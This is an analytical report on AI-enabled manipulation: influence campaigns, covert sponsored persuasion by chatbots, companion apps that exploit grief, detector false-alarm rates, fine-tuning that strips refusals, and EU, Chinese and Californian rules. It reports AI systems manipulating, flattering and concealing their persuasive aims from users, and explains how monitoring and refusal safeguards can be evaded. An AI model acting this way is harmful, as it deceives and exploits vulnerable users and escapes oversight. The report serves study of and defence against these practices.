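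The documents are much better evidence of what GoLaxy collected and intended than of what it achieved. A firm that sells propaganda has reason to exaggerate how well its system works. Vanderbilt University (2025) says only that campaigns were "apparently deployed" in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and an essay by its researchers in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) refers to the company's "activities and claims". Brett Benson, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says that cost, scale and human labour no longer limit the reach of propaganda. That goes too far, because AI has made messages cheaper to write without making people more willing to read them.

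The profiles of politicians are worrying even if GoLaxy never changed public opinion. The 117 members profiled are more than a fifth of Congress, and a message that influences one committee chair may matter more than one that moves millions of voters by 0.2 points. A legislator might also be easier to mislead about what voters think than about the merits of a bill. Gradient Institute's *Investigating Manipulative Applications of Generative AI* includes this kind of deception among the scenarios its researchers are developing as demonstrations, so someone could try it, but the paper is not evidence that anyone has.

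AI companies have caught several campaigns in progress. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI banned accounts involved in a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns* describes a professional service that sold influence to clients and used Claude to write material and to make tactical decisions for more than 100 automated social media accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* links the cases in that report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. As CyberScoop points out, Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they do not show what misuse usually looks like.

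There is little sign that these campaigns persuade many people. Tadepalli mentions OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, which rated five operations on the six-point Breakout Scale. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none of the five scored above 2. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, those operations used much older models, and a campaign that fooled everyone would not appear in the report. Tadepalli also says he has never seen a bot account change anyone's mind, but he would be unlikely to notice if one did.

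Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion by secretly posting AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Some accounts falsely claimed personal experience of the subject, including one that posed as a rape survivor, and some comments used guesses about the person they were answering, based on that person's earlier posts. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The researchers had claimed in a draft that the comments changed minds far more often than human comments did, but they decided not to publish after an outcry, so the claim was never peer reviewed. People also visit ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so even a sound result would reveal little about persuading people who don't want to hear them.

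### Selling through a chatbot

A shop or an AI company can profit if its chatbot recommends the products that earn it the most. The chatbot hardly needs a personal profile to do this, since shoppers say what they are looking for. AI makes it cheap to give every customer a salesperson, and the same model can answer a question and promote a product in one paragraph. A shopper who has learned to skip the advertisements above a list of search results may not notice which parts of a chatbot's answer are promotion.

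In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would have produced a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

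Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
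| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The chatbot's arguments mattered much more than the order in which it showed the books. The warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6 per cent of participants reported any bias. An operator may therefore have to choose between selling as much as possible and going unnoticed.

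More than 60 per cent of participants in every group chose to swap their book for one dollar, and people are probably easier to steer when they value what they are choosing so little. Participants who talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as the others, so there is no sign that they were less happy with them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect small purchases, but it does not show that one could sell people an expensive loan they do not need.

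Companies are moving towards advertising in chatbots. Schneier on Security argues that OpenAI started a race to collect data on users' behaviour for advertising when it launched a search feature in 2024 and a web browser in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of advertisements and AI "unsettling" but now says that apps can carry advertisements without losing users' trust. Some users suspect that ChatGPT's answers already contain paid recommendations, but this is unconfirmed. The companion apps that make users feel guilty for leaving come closer to a documented case of exploitation, although the tests by De Freitas and colleagues recorded only what the apps wrote, not whether anyone at the companies intended it.

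### Control and harassment of one person

The operator may also be someone the target knows, such as an abusive partner, a stalker or a hostile employer, or it may be a state that wants to silence a critic. A partner already knows more than any software could infer, including what the target is ashamed of and whom they turn to for help. AI reduces the effort and skill needed to manipulate the target. Someone who writes badly or loses his temper can have a chatbot produce calm, plausible messages for as long as he likes, and a stranger can use one to imitate a person the target trusts.

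The documented cases mainly involve states. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. It also reports that users of a small set of accounts, probably from China, asked for information about people in the United States and advice on face-swapping software. An operator without personal knowledge of a target would begin by collecting such information, though collecting it is not yet manipulation. OpenAI's report has a separate category for "virtual targeting", and Anthropic's September 2026 report includes surveillance among the harms it covers.

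None of the case studies in OpenAI's report is about an abusive partner or relative. This is weak evidence that such abuse is rare, because an AI company would find it hard to recognise. Many people ask for help writing a message to a former partner, and the thirtieth message to someone who has asked to be left alone may look as innocent as the first. Surveys of victims and the organisations that support them would be a better way to find out how common this abuse is.

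Slightly more effective messages could matter a great deal to the target of an abusive partner. The partner does not have to compete for attention and may already have cut the target off from friends who would disagree.

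## Why technical barriers are weak

Most technical defences share the difficulty that AI companies have in recognising an abusive partner: what they can see may look innocent. In 2021 Barnes suggested four kinds of defence:

- Developers avoid building very persuasive systems, or keep people from spending too much time with them.
- Society learns to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, then bans the manipulative ones or attaches warnings to them.
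- People use AI tools to filter out manipulative material.
- People get other help, such as a way to check that they are talking to a human, or training in critical thinking.

Bans, warnings and filters all require someone to distinguish manipulation from honest influence. Developers could avoid making this distinction by not building persuasive systems at all, but then people would lose systems they want.

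### The same ability makes a good tutor

An AI system that couldn't work out how a person thinks and what would persuade them would be worse at manipulating people, but also much less useful to them. A tutor has to notice where a pupil's reasoning goes wrong and find the explanation that will change his mind. A health adviser does better if she knows that a patient avoids vaccines because he fears needles, not because he distrusts drug companies. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people choose persuasion, for example when they sign up for coaching or a weight-loss programme.

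Some of the best evidence of the benefit concerns conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examines why conversations with an AI reduced such beliefs by unusually large amounts in the same researchers' 2024 experiments. In two new experiments with 2,193 Americans, most participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI argued against it. The researchers changed one feature at a time. The AI remained effective when it wrote half as much, when they told it to inform rather than persuade, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. Its effect shrank substantially only when they told it to persuade without facts or arguments.

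Restricting a model to arguments may not prevent manipulation, because a model can also use arguments to spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and told a version of GPT-4o to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and how many of the model's claims an AI fact-checker rated false.

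| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained to remove its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8 |
| Ordinary version, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9 |

The ordinary model's safeguards made no clear difference. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by nearly two-thirds and left the beneficial one roughly intact, so developers can partly separate the two uses. However, an operator who writes the instructions can leave that one out. The instruction also favoured the beneficial use here because about nine in ten of the theories were false. The grief message to the widower may contain no false claim, so a model following the instruction could still write it.

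Users' reactions don't reliably show whether an AI is informing or misleading them. In the experiment with the retrained model, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the arguments as stronger, and gained more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against one. Costello and colleagues then had an AI rebut the false claims, and belief in the theory fell to about six points below its starting level. A correction can therefore undo the damage, but only if someone knows whom the system misled and with which claims.

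### What a single message hides

A reviewer who sees only one message may find nothing wrong with it. Suppose a companion app writes to a widower, "Your daughter may be busy tonight, but I'm here if you'd like to talk." For most users, this would be ordinary kindness. It becomes manipulation if the app sends the message whenever he mentions ringing his daughter, because it has learned that he renews his subscription when he has nobody else to talk to. To detect this, a reviewer would need his history with the app and some idea of what the system could have written instead.

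An operator can also manipulate people by selecting which true material they see. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2020 essay worried about a search engine that chooses which pages to show someone researching a question. The person would come to the conclusion the operator wanted, and hold it more firmly because he had apparently reached it himself.

El-Sayed and colleagues propose that developers first address the methods most likely to do harm in themselves, with deception at the top of the list and personalisation at the bottom. That order makes sense for methods considered one at a time, but developers who followed it would leave personalisation until last, even though it can make an otherwise innocent sentence manipulative.

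A better way to find this kind of manipulation is to compare what a system tells different people. A tester creates many accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user is bereaved, and asks the same question from each. Williams and colleagues changed only a simulated user's character traits and found that the chatbot's advice changed too. If a system mistreats 2 per cent of its users, 150 randomly chosen test profiles have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that it mistreats. If it mistreats one user in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 profiles for the same chance, which software can easily generate.

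Testing a system with invented user profiles and comparing its responses is one of the more promising defences, but the profiles have to resemble the real victims. A new account lacks the months of personal disclosures that a companion app may exploit, and just twenty yes-or-no traits make more than a million possible profiles. Someone must also decide which differences in the responses are wrong, since a system should talk differently to a bereaved man and a student planning a party.

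Outsiders can rarely compare what a chatbot tells different real users. When a company shows the same television advertisement to millions of people, a rival or a journalist can see it and complain, but a chatbot's users see only their own conversations. Researchers can ask people to donate their chat histories, as Zaman and Garimella did, but someone in an intense relationship with a companion app may be especially reluctant to share them. The company that runs the chatbot can usually read everything, but it may itself be responsible for the manipulation. To protect users, it would also have to search their most private conversations.

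### Why most alarms would be false

A company with millions of users has far too many conversations for its staff to read, so it would need software to look for manipulation. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of conversations are manipulative, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 are manipulative and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 honest ones. The share of alarms that are correct is:

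950 ÷ (950 + 19,980) = 4.5 per cent

More than 95% of the detector's alarms are false, even though it classifies most conversations correctly. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would raise about 2.1 million alarms daily. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 22,000 people working eight-hour days. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 honest conversations.

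Current detectors may well be less accurate than the one in this example. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge decide whether a message tried to persuade at all, which is easier than deciding whether it manipulates. The judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 84 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent on clearly harmful subjects. The researchers deliberately included many unusual cases, so the judge may do better on ordinary messages.

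A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If an equally accurate detector with independent errors examined the flagged conversations, about 900 correct alarms and 400 false ones would remain. In practice, both detectors would probably wrongly flag the same honest conversations, such as a good counsellor talking frankly about guilt.

A company can also analyse all of a business customer's conversations together. With the same detector, an honest customer would trigger about 20 alarms per 1,000 conversations. A customer whose system manipulated people in a tenth of its conversations would trigger about 113, far more than chance could explain. But if the system manipulated someone in only one conversation in a thousand, the customer would trigger about 21 and look honest. Monitoring is therefore much better at catching a customer whose system manipulates many people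 than one whose system manipulates only the few who are most vulnerable.

### Testing models and teaching them to refuse

Developers can also test a model before they release it, and such tests can find manipulative tactics that nobody requested. When Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one of the eight tactics they looked for. When they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8 per cent of its replies did.

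A good test result would not guarantee much about other uses of the model. The model influenced participants most on finance and least on health, and results from India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and maligning other people with more. Perhaps the model used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. The researchers also left highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people for later work, so their test provides little evidence about the widower's companion app.

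Kowal and colleagues tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. Their benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, tells a model to persuade a simulated user on each of 600 topics, from harmless facts to mass murder. GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with 100 clearly harmful acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit those acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

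Developers can close this gap, at least for obvious cases. Several models in the same test, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly always refused to argue for the most harmful acts. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on spreading conspiracy theories, the newer GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely.

Refusal training is much less useful against requests that sound reasonable. Few models would refuse to write a warm message reminding a customer what he will lose by leaving. A system that has learned to send such messages because they increase renewals can do so without anyone requesting them.

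Retraining can also remove refusals. Kowal and colleagues did this to GPT-4o through the service OpenAI offers customers for adapting its models, without access to the model's parameters. The refusal rate fell from between 9 and 39 per cent, depending on the kind of harm, to no more than 2 per cent.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI can tighten the checks on its retraining service or expel a customer, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded copies. Someone with moderate skill and a suitable computer can train a copy on messages that had the effect they want and run it where no company can monitor it. Old copies still work even if the developer later releases a safer version. Persuasion training can make a small model roughly as persuasive as a large commercial one. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a copy that someone else had already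 altered to refuse less.

Other barriers remain. A fraudster still has to reach people and collect their money, so a phone company or bank may be able to stop him without knowing which model he used. Safeguards on commercial chatbots still protect the people who use them. People can also use open-weight models to defend themselves, by running one on their own computer to check the messages they receive.

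### Limiting memory and sensors

A company can limit what a system remembers and senses without recognising manipulation, which is an advantage over monitoring. An assistant that deletes each conversation cannot connect a user's sleepless nights in March with his shrinking savings in May. One without access to a camera or heart-rate monitor cannot adjust its tone to what they record.

Removing an AI system's memory makes it less useful, since a tutor without memory cannot track which mistakes a pupil keeps making. One compromise would be to let a system use what people confide to answer their questions, but withhold this information from any part of the system that recommends products or asks for subscription renewals.

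Even strict limits on what an AI system remembers would protect people only partly, because people reveal a good deal within a single conversation. Flattery and hints that there is more to say also work without a stored profile. Such limits should help most against slow manipulation that uses what a person has confided over months, though there is still little evidence about how well this kind of manipulation works.

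### Labels and warnings

Another simple defence is to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The earlier experiments reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) had mixed results. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know the source.

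Later experiments that measured changes of opinion found that authorship labels had almost no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message written by GPT-4o. Some participants read that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although most participants believed them.

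People may react more strongly when they learn what the system is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They tested three conditions:

- With no label, opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position.
- With a prominent "AI-generated" label, they moved 13.1 points.
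- With the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, they moved 6.3 points. The card gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide that it was trying to persuade.

The plain label added almost no information, since at least 98 per cent of participants who saw no label knew anyway that they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure halved the effect, and participants who saw it favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

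This is the best result so far for any kind of warning, but it may not hold in everyday use. People may stop reading a card they see every day. A fraudster will not display one, and a company might describe its aims misleadingly unless somebody checks. The warning also doesn't help people tell good arguments from bad ones. The chatbot argued from facts and evidence, so a health service that used such a chatbot honestly might also lose much of its influence.

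Warning people about the system's purpose does not always work either. Costello and colleagues told one group of conspiracy believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and it still reduced their belief substantially. That group had only 132 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest drop in the AI's influence, but they would probably have noticed if the effect had halved. The British participants had also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, and the concealment may have put them off more than the aim itself.

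*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings protect people from a flattering chatbot. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. The strongest warning, which stayed on screen throughout, explained that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and that this could harm their relationships and wellbeing. It slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers say such warnings may give "a false sense of protection".

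The warning may still have helped a little, since the results are compatible with it reducing people's sense of being in the right by up to 0.2 standard deviations. But it did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings. Unlike an argument, a feeling of support contains nothing that a distrustful person can check for flaws.

Warnings would matter less if people could learn to resist manipulation without them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that AI can correct people's beliefs without teaching them a lasting ability to judge claims for themselves. This finding concerns correction by a chatbot, though, and a course designed to teach critical thinking might do better.

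### An AI that screens messages

A personal AI could read the messages its user receives and warn him about manipulation. It would have a good deal of information about him, so it might recognise why a stranger had chosen to mention his late wife. A smaller share of its alarms would also be false than if a company monitored every conversation, because manipulation is probably more common in messages from strangers than in conversations generally. If 5 per cent of those messages were manipulative, the detector in the earlier example would be correct in 71 per cent of its alarms.

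Such a tool would be most useful where it could check facts, such as whether a phone number really belongs to a bank or a discount really ends on Thursday. With a political argument or an appeal to loyalty, it would have to judge whether the message gave the user good reasons or was merely persuasive. Nobody knows how to train an AI to do this reliably. A tool that learned from its user's approval would tend to let through whatever the user already agreed with. Paid raters might not solve the problem. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that raters may not notice manipulation and may even prefer replies that flatter them. Barnes thought even careful attempts to make AI truthful could lock in people's existing biases.

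When Kokotajlo wrote that defences would improve, one reader asked which defences he meant. The reader could think of only two that would work in the long run. One was for AI systems to learn to tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, which the reader thought would require solving "meta-philosophy", roughly the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. The other was for people to block all information except what came from humans and AI systems they trusted.

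Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run. For the nearer future, he had some hope for debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and try to expose each other's errors, though he was not confident it would work. He also thought new technology might help people reason together in ways nobody had yet thought of, as Wikipedia did.

Blocking outside information would stop strangers from manipulating people, but also from correcting them. Barnes worried that groups with strong ideologies would isolate themselves and their children in this way for fear of other people's AI.

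The user also has to trust the screening tool, which would be better placed to manipulate him than most of the people it screens out. It would hold a detailed profile of him and influence what he reads, much like the assistant bot Barnes described. If it deleted messages before he saw them, he could not check its decisions. A safer tool would show him every message and explain its warnings, and he could compare them with those from a rival company's tool. But a man who has spent three months falling in love with a scammer may not want warnings, and he can switch the tool off.

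## What laws and company policies forbid, and what they miss

A law can protect even someone who has switched off the warnings, because it restricts the operator rather than relying on the target. The European Union's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulation. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the law.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

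The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions, and an authority has to establish all of them:

- *An AI system.* Someone sells, supplies or uses one.
- *Technique.* The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- *Distortion.* The techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
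- *Significant harm.* The decision causes it to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each condition, but courts may disagree.

The Commission reads the condition about technique broadly. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission says a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intends to manipulate. For example, a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback during training, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so an obvious guilt trip can qualify. Manipulation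 that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took suitable precautions.

To show distortion, an authority only has to prove that the technique was likely to change someone's behaviour, not that it did. It normally considers how an average member of the targeted group would respond. That test would work poorly for the message to the widower, because a line about missing a last goodbye would mean little to the average subscriber. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly tailored.

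The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises would not normally count, but encouraging someone to self-harm would. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is harder to measure. It does not hold companies responsible for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen, such as depression caused by other events in a user's life.

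Whether the ban applies depends heavily on harm, so two apps could look identical at release and still be treated differently. In the Commission's examples, the ban may apply to a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. It does not apply to another app that keeps users more engaged through a human-like design and responses to their emotions, but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

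### Vulnerable groups and emotion recognition

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to show that the system impaired the target's ability to make an informed decision.

Temporary social or economic situations, such as unemployment or heavy debt, can count. The European Commission says loneliness and "grievances" do not, because anyone may experience them. Grief would presumably fall outside the list for the same reason, though exploiting it could still breach the first ban. The vulnerability must also result from belonging to a listed group, so an elderly widower would not qualify merely because he is old and grieving.

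This approach suits fraud aimed at pensioners better than it suits personalised manipulation, which can exploit weaknesses that do not follow such categories.

The Act separately bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, companies may use emotion recognition, but the law classes it as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Commission considers it manipulation if a seller secretly reads customers' emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. It sees no significant harm in a music service that detects a listener's mood and picks songs to match.

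The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It does not cover a chatbot that infers a user's mood from the words they type. This is a large gap, because people tell chatbots how they feel.

### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A companion-app start-up with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €350,000. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

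The Act largely exempts private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission says this exemption does not cover crimes, so an abusive partner who uses a chatbot for criminal harassment could still fall under the Act. The Act does not restrict him if his behaviour is cruel but legal.

By late November 2026, no fine under either ban had been widely reported. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that enforcement of existing European rules is too slow and complicated to stop the harm. The best-known penalty against a companion app came under data protection law, which did not require the regulator to prove that the app had manipulated anyone. In 2025, Italy's privacy regulator fined the company behind Replika €5 million, mainly for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to keep children out.

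### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

European consumer law already forbids misleading and aggressive selling, even when it causes no significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the main law on the subject, from 2005. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) examines the proposal article by article. Any business selling to consumers would have to avoid interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate" them. This should cover a countdown timer on a discount that never really ends. It is less clear whether a sentence a chatbot writes for one user counts as part of an interface.

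The proposal would also redefine vulnerable consumers to include people affected by "any specific misfortune" serious enough to impair their judgement. That describes the widower much better than the AI Act's list does. But the proposed limits on personalised advertising protect only minors and sensitive categories of data. The proposal leaves out a broader ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favoured.

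Adults would be able to switch off features that encourage excessive use. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists streaks, unprompted notifications and "simulated relationships" among them. The widower is unlikely to switch off the relationship, since it is what he pays for, but switching off notifications would at least stop the message at eleven at night. Several members of the European Parliament think this option is too weak. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt objects that it makes users responsible for resisting designs intended to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until users agree to them. That seems the better default, because people rarely change settings, though someone already attached to a companion would probably agree to them.

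Another provision covers AI agents that make purchases for people. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract must disclose the payment and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels and a warning made little difference to what people chose, so disclosure alone can't be relied on. Having to confirm the purchase may help more than a label. The provision seems to leave out chatbots that recommend a product without buying it.

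The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches. Consumers, organisations and competitors could still bring their own claims, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only a year after the law enters into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence.

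### Rules for companions and for the largest models

China and California have written rules for chatbots that act like people. China's took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 told providers not to design services to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbade companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. An inspector could check that last rule by saying goodbye to the app a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and would not need to prove that any user suffered serious harm.

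California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people chatting, but legislators removed that restriction. The law does not stop an app from making an adult feel guilty for leaving.

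The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the models that such products are built on. Developers who sign it agree to assess their most powerful models for four main risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. That description would have covered the 117 members of Congress whom GoLaxy profiled if they had been European, but it doesn't cover the targeting of one widower. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

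### What the companies forbid

AI companies have two kinds of policy on manipulation. One sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in the company's own models, and the other prohibits customers from using those models in certain ways.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm. A model that reaches the threshold needs extra precautions.

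OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it as one of a few major risks, but the new one covers only risks that meet stricter criteria. One is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The decision is partly reasonable, because persuasion experiments have found nothing close to harm on that scale. But OpenAI made it in the same month that its flattering GPT-4o update passed most of the company's checks. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests, which are better suited to the danger that companion apps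 pose.

Anthropic deals with manipulation largely through its usage policy. Until September 2025, the policy banned all material for political campaigns and lobbying. Anthropic then narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. The new rule roughly follows the distinction between persuasion and personalised manipulation, and it lets a candidate use AI to draft a speech. But such rules apply to customers and do not stop a company from training its own chatbot to please people too much. The company can also rewrite them at any time.

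### A companion app that uses guilt

The widower's app would probably meet the AI Act's condition on technique, because its message exploits his grief and he may be unable to resist it even if he sees what it is doing. The company's renewal figures could help show distortion if they had a rise like the six-point one in the earlier example.

The case would probably fail because the authority could not show significant harm. A month's subscription is not a significant financial loss, and the authority cannot add everyone's losses together, because the European Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant. If a million people received the message and the subscription cost €10, the company would earn an extra €600,000 a month without seriously harming anyone's finances. The authority would have to prove psychological harm instead, such as unhealthy dependence. Even the four-week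 experiment by Fang and colleagues could not establish whether heavy use made people dependent or dependent people used the chatbot more.

Consumer law offers a better chance. When courts decide whether a sales practice is aggressive, they can already consider whether the seller exploited a customer's misfortune that it knew about. The company might reply that only its software, and no employee, knew of the wife's death, but that defence should fail. The 2005 law also bans outright telling a customer that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if the customer does not buy. A chatbot has no livelihood, but one that says it exists only for the user appeals to guilt in much the same way.

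### A campaign bot that tells each voter a different truth

A candidate's chatbot might tell pensioners about her promise to protect pensions and students about her promise to cut fees, but tell neither group that she would raise taxes to pay for both. If every statement is true, it is unclear whether this meets the condition on technique. The European Commission notes that European courts have found accurate information misleading when its presentation distorts consumers' decisions, but says that personalising content is not manipulative in itself. An investigator would have to compare many private conversations just to discover the pattern.

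Distortion would be difficult to prove because the ballot is secret. The condition on harm would probably not be met, since voting for a different candidate does not injure voters or cost them money. The Commission mentions wider harm to society only as something that can add to the other kinds of harm. A bot that lied to every voter might therefore escape the ban.

Another European law, the regulation on political advertising, is more useful here. Since October 2025 it has applied in full, and it allows campaigns to target online advertisements using personal data only if voters provided the data themselves and gave explicit consent. It also forbids profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions. Authorities can enforce these rules without proving harm. However, the law was plainly written with advertisements in mind, and the campaign could argue that adapting to what a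 voter has just typed is conversation, not targeted advertising. American campaigns such as Ace Parsi's do not have to follow the law.

### A foreign operator with an open-weight model

Here the conditions can be easy to meet. A fraudster abroad who uses a chatbot to sell fake investments to people in Germany deceives them, distorts their decisions and takes their savings. The Act applies to foreign operators whose systems produce results used in the EU, and its exemption for open-source software does not cover banned practices. But the authority cannot prove who did it. Even if it could, it would have little hope of collecting a fine from a guarded compound in Myanmar. With covert political influence, it would also face the same difficulties over harm and distortion as with the campaign bot.

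The authority could look to the model's developer instead. The European Commission expects companies that supply AI systems to guard against misuse they can reasonably foresee, where the precautions are feasible and proportionate. But the bans apply to finished systems, and someone who publishes a model's parameters may not have supplied one. The duties on the most powerful models do not help much either. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Llama 3.1 8B, which persuasion training made about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The usual estimate of computing is six times the product of the two:

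6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

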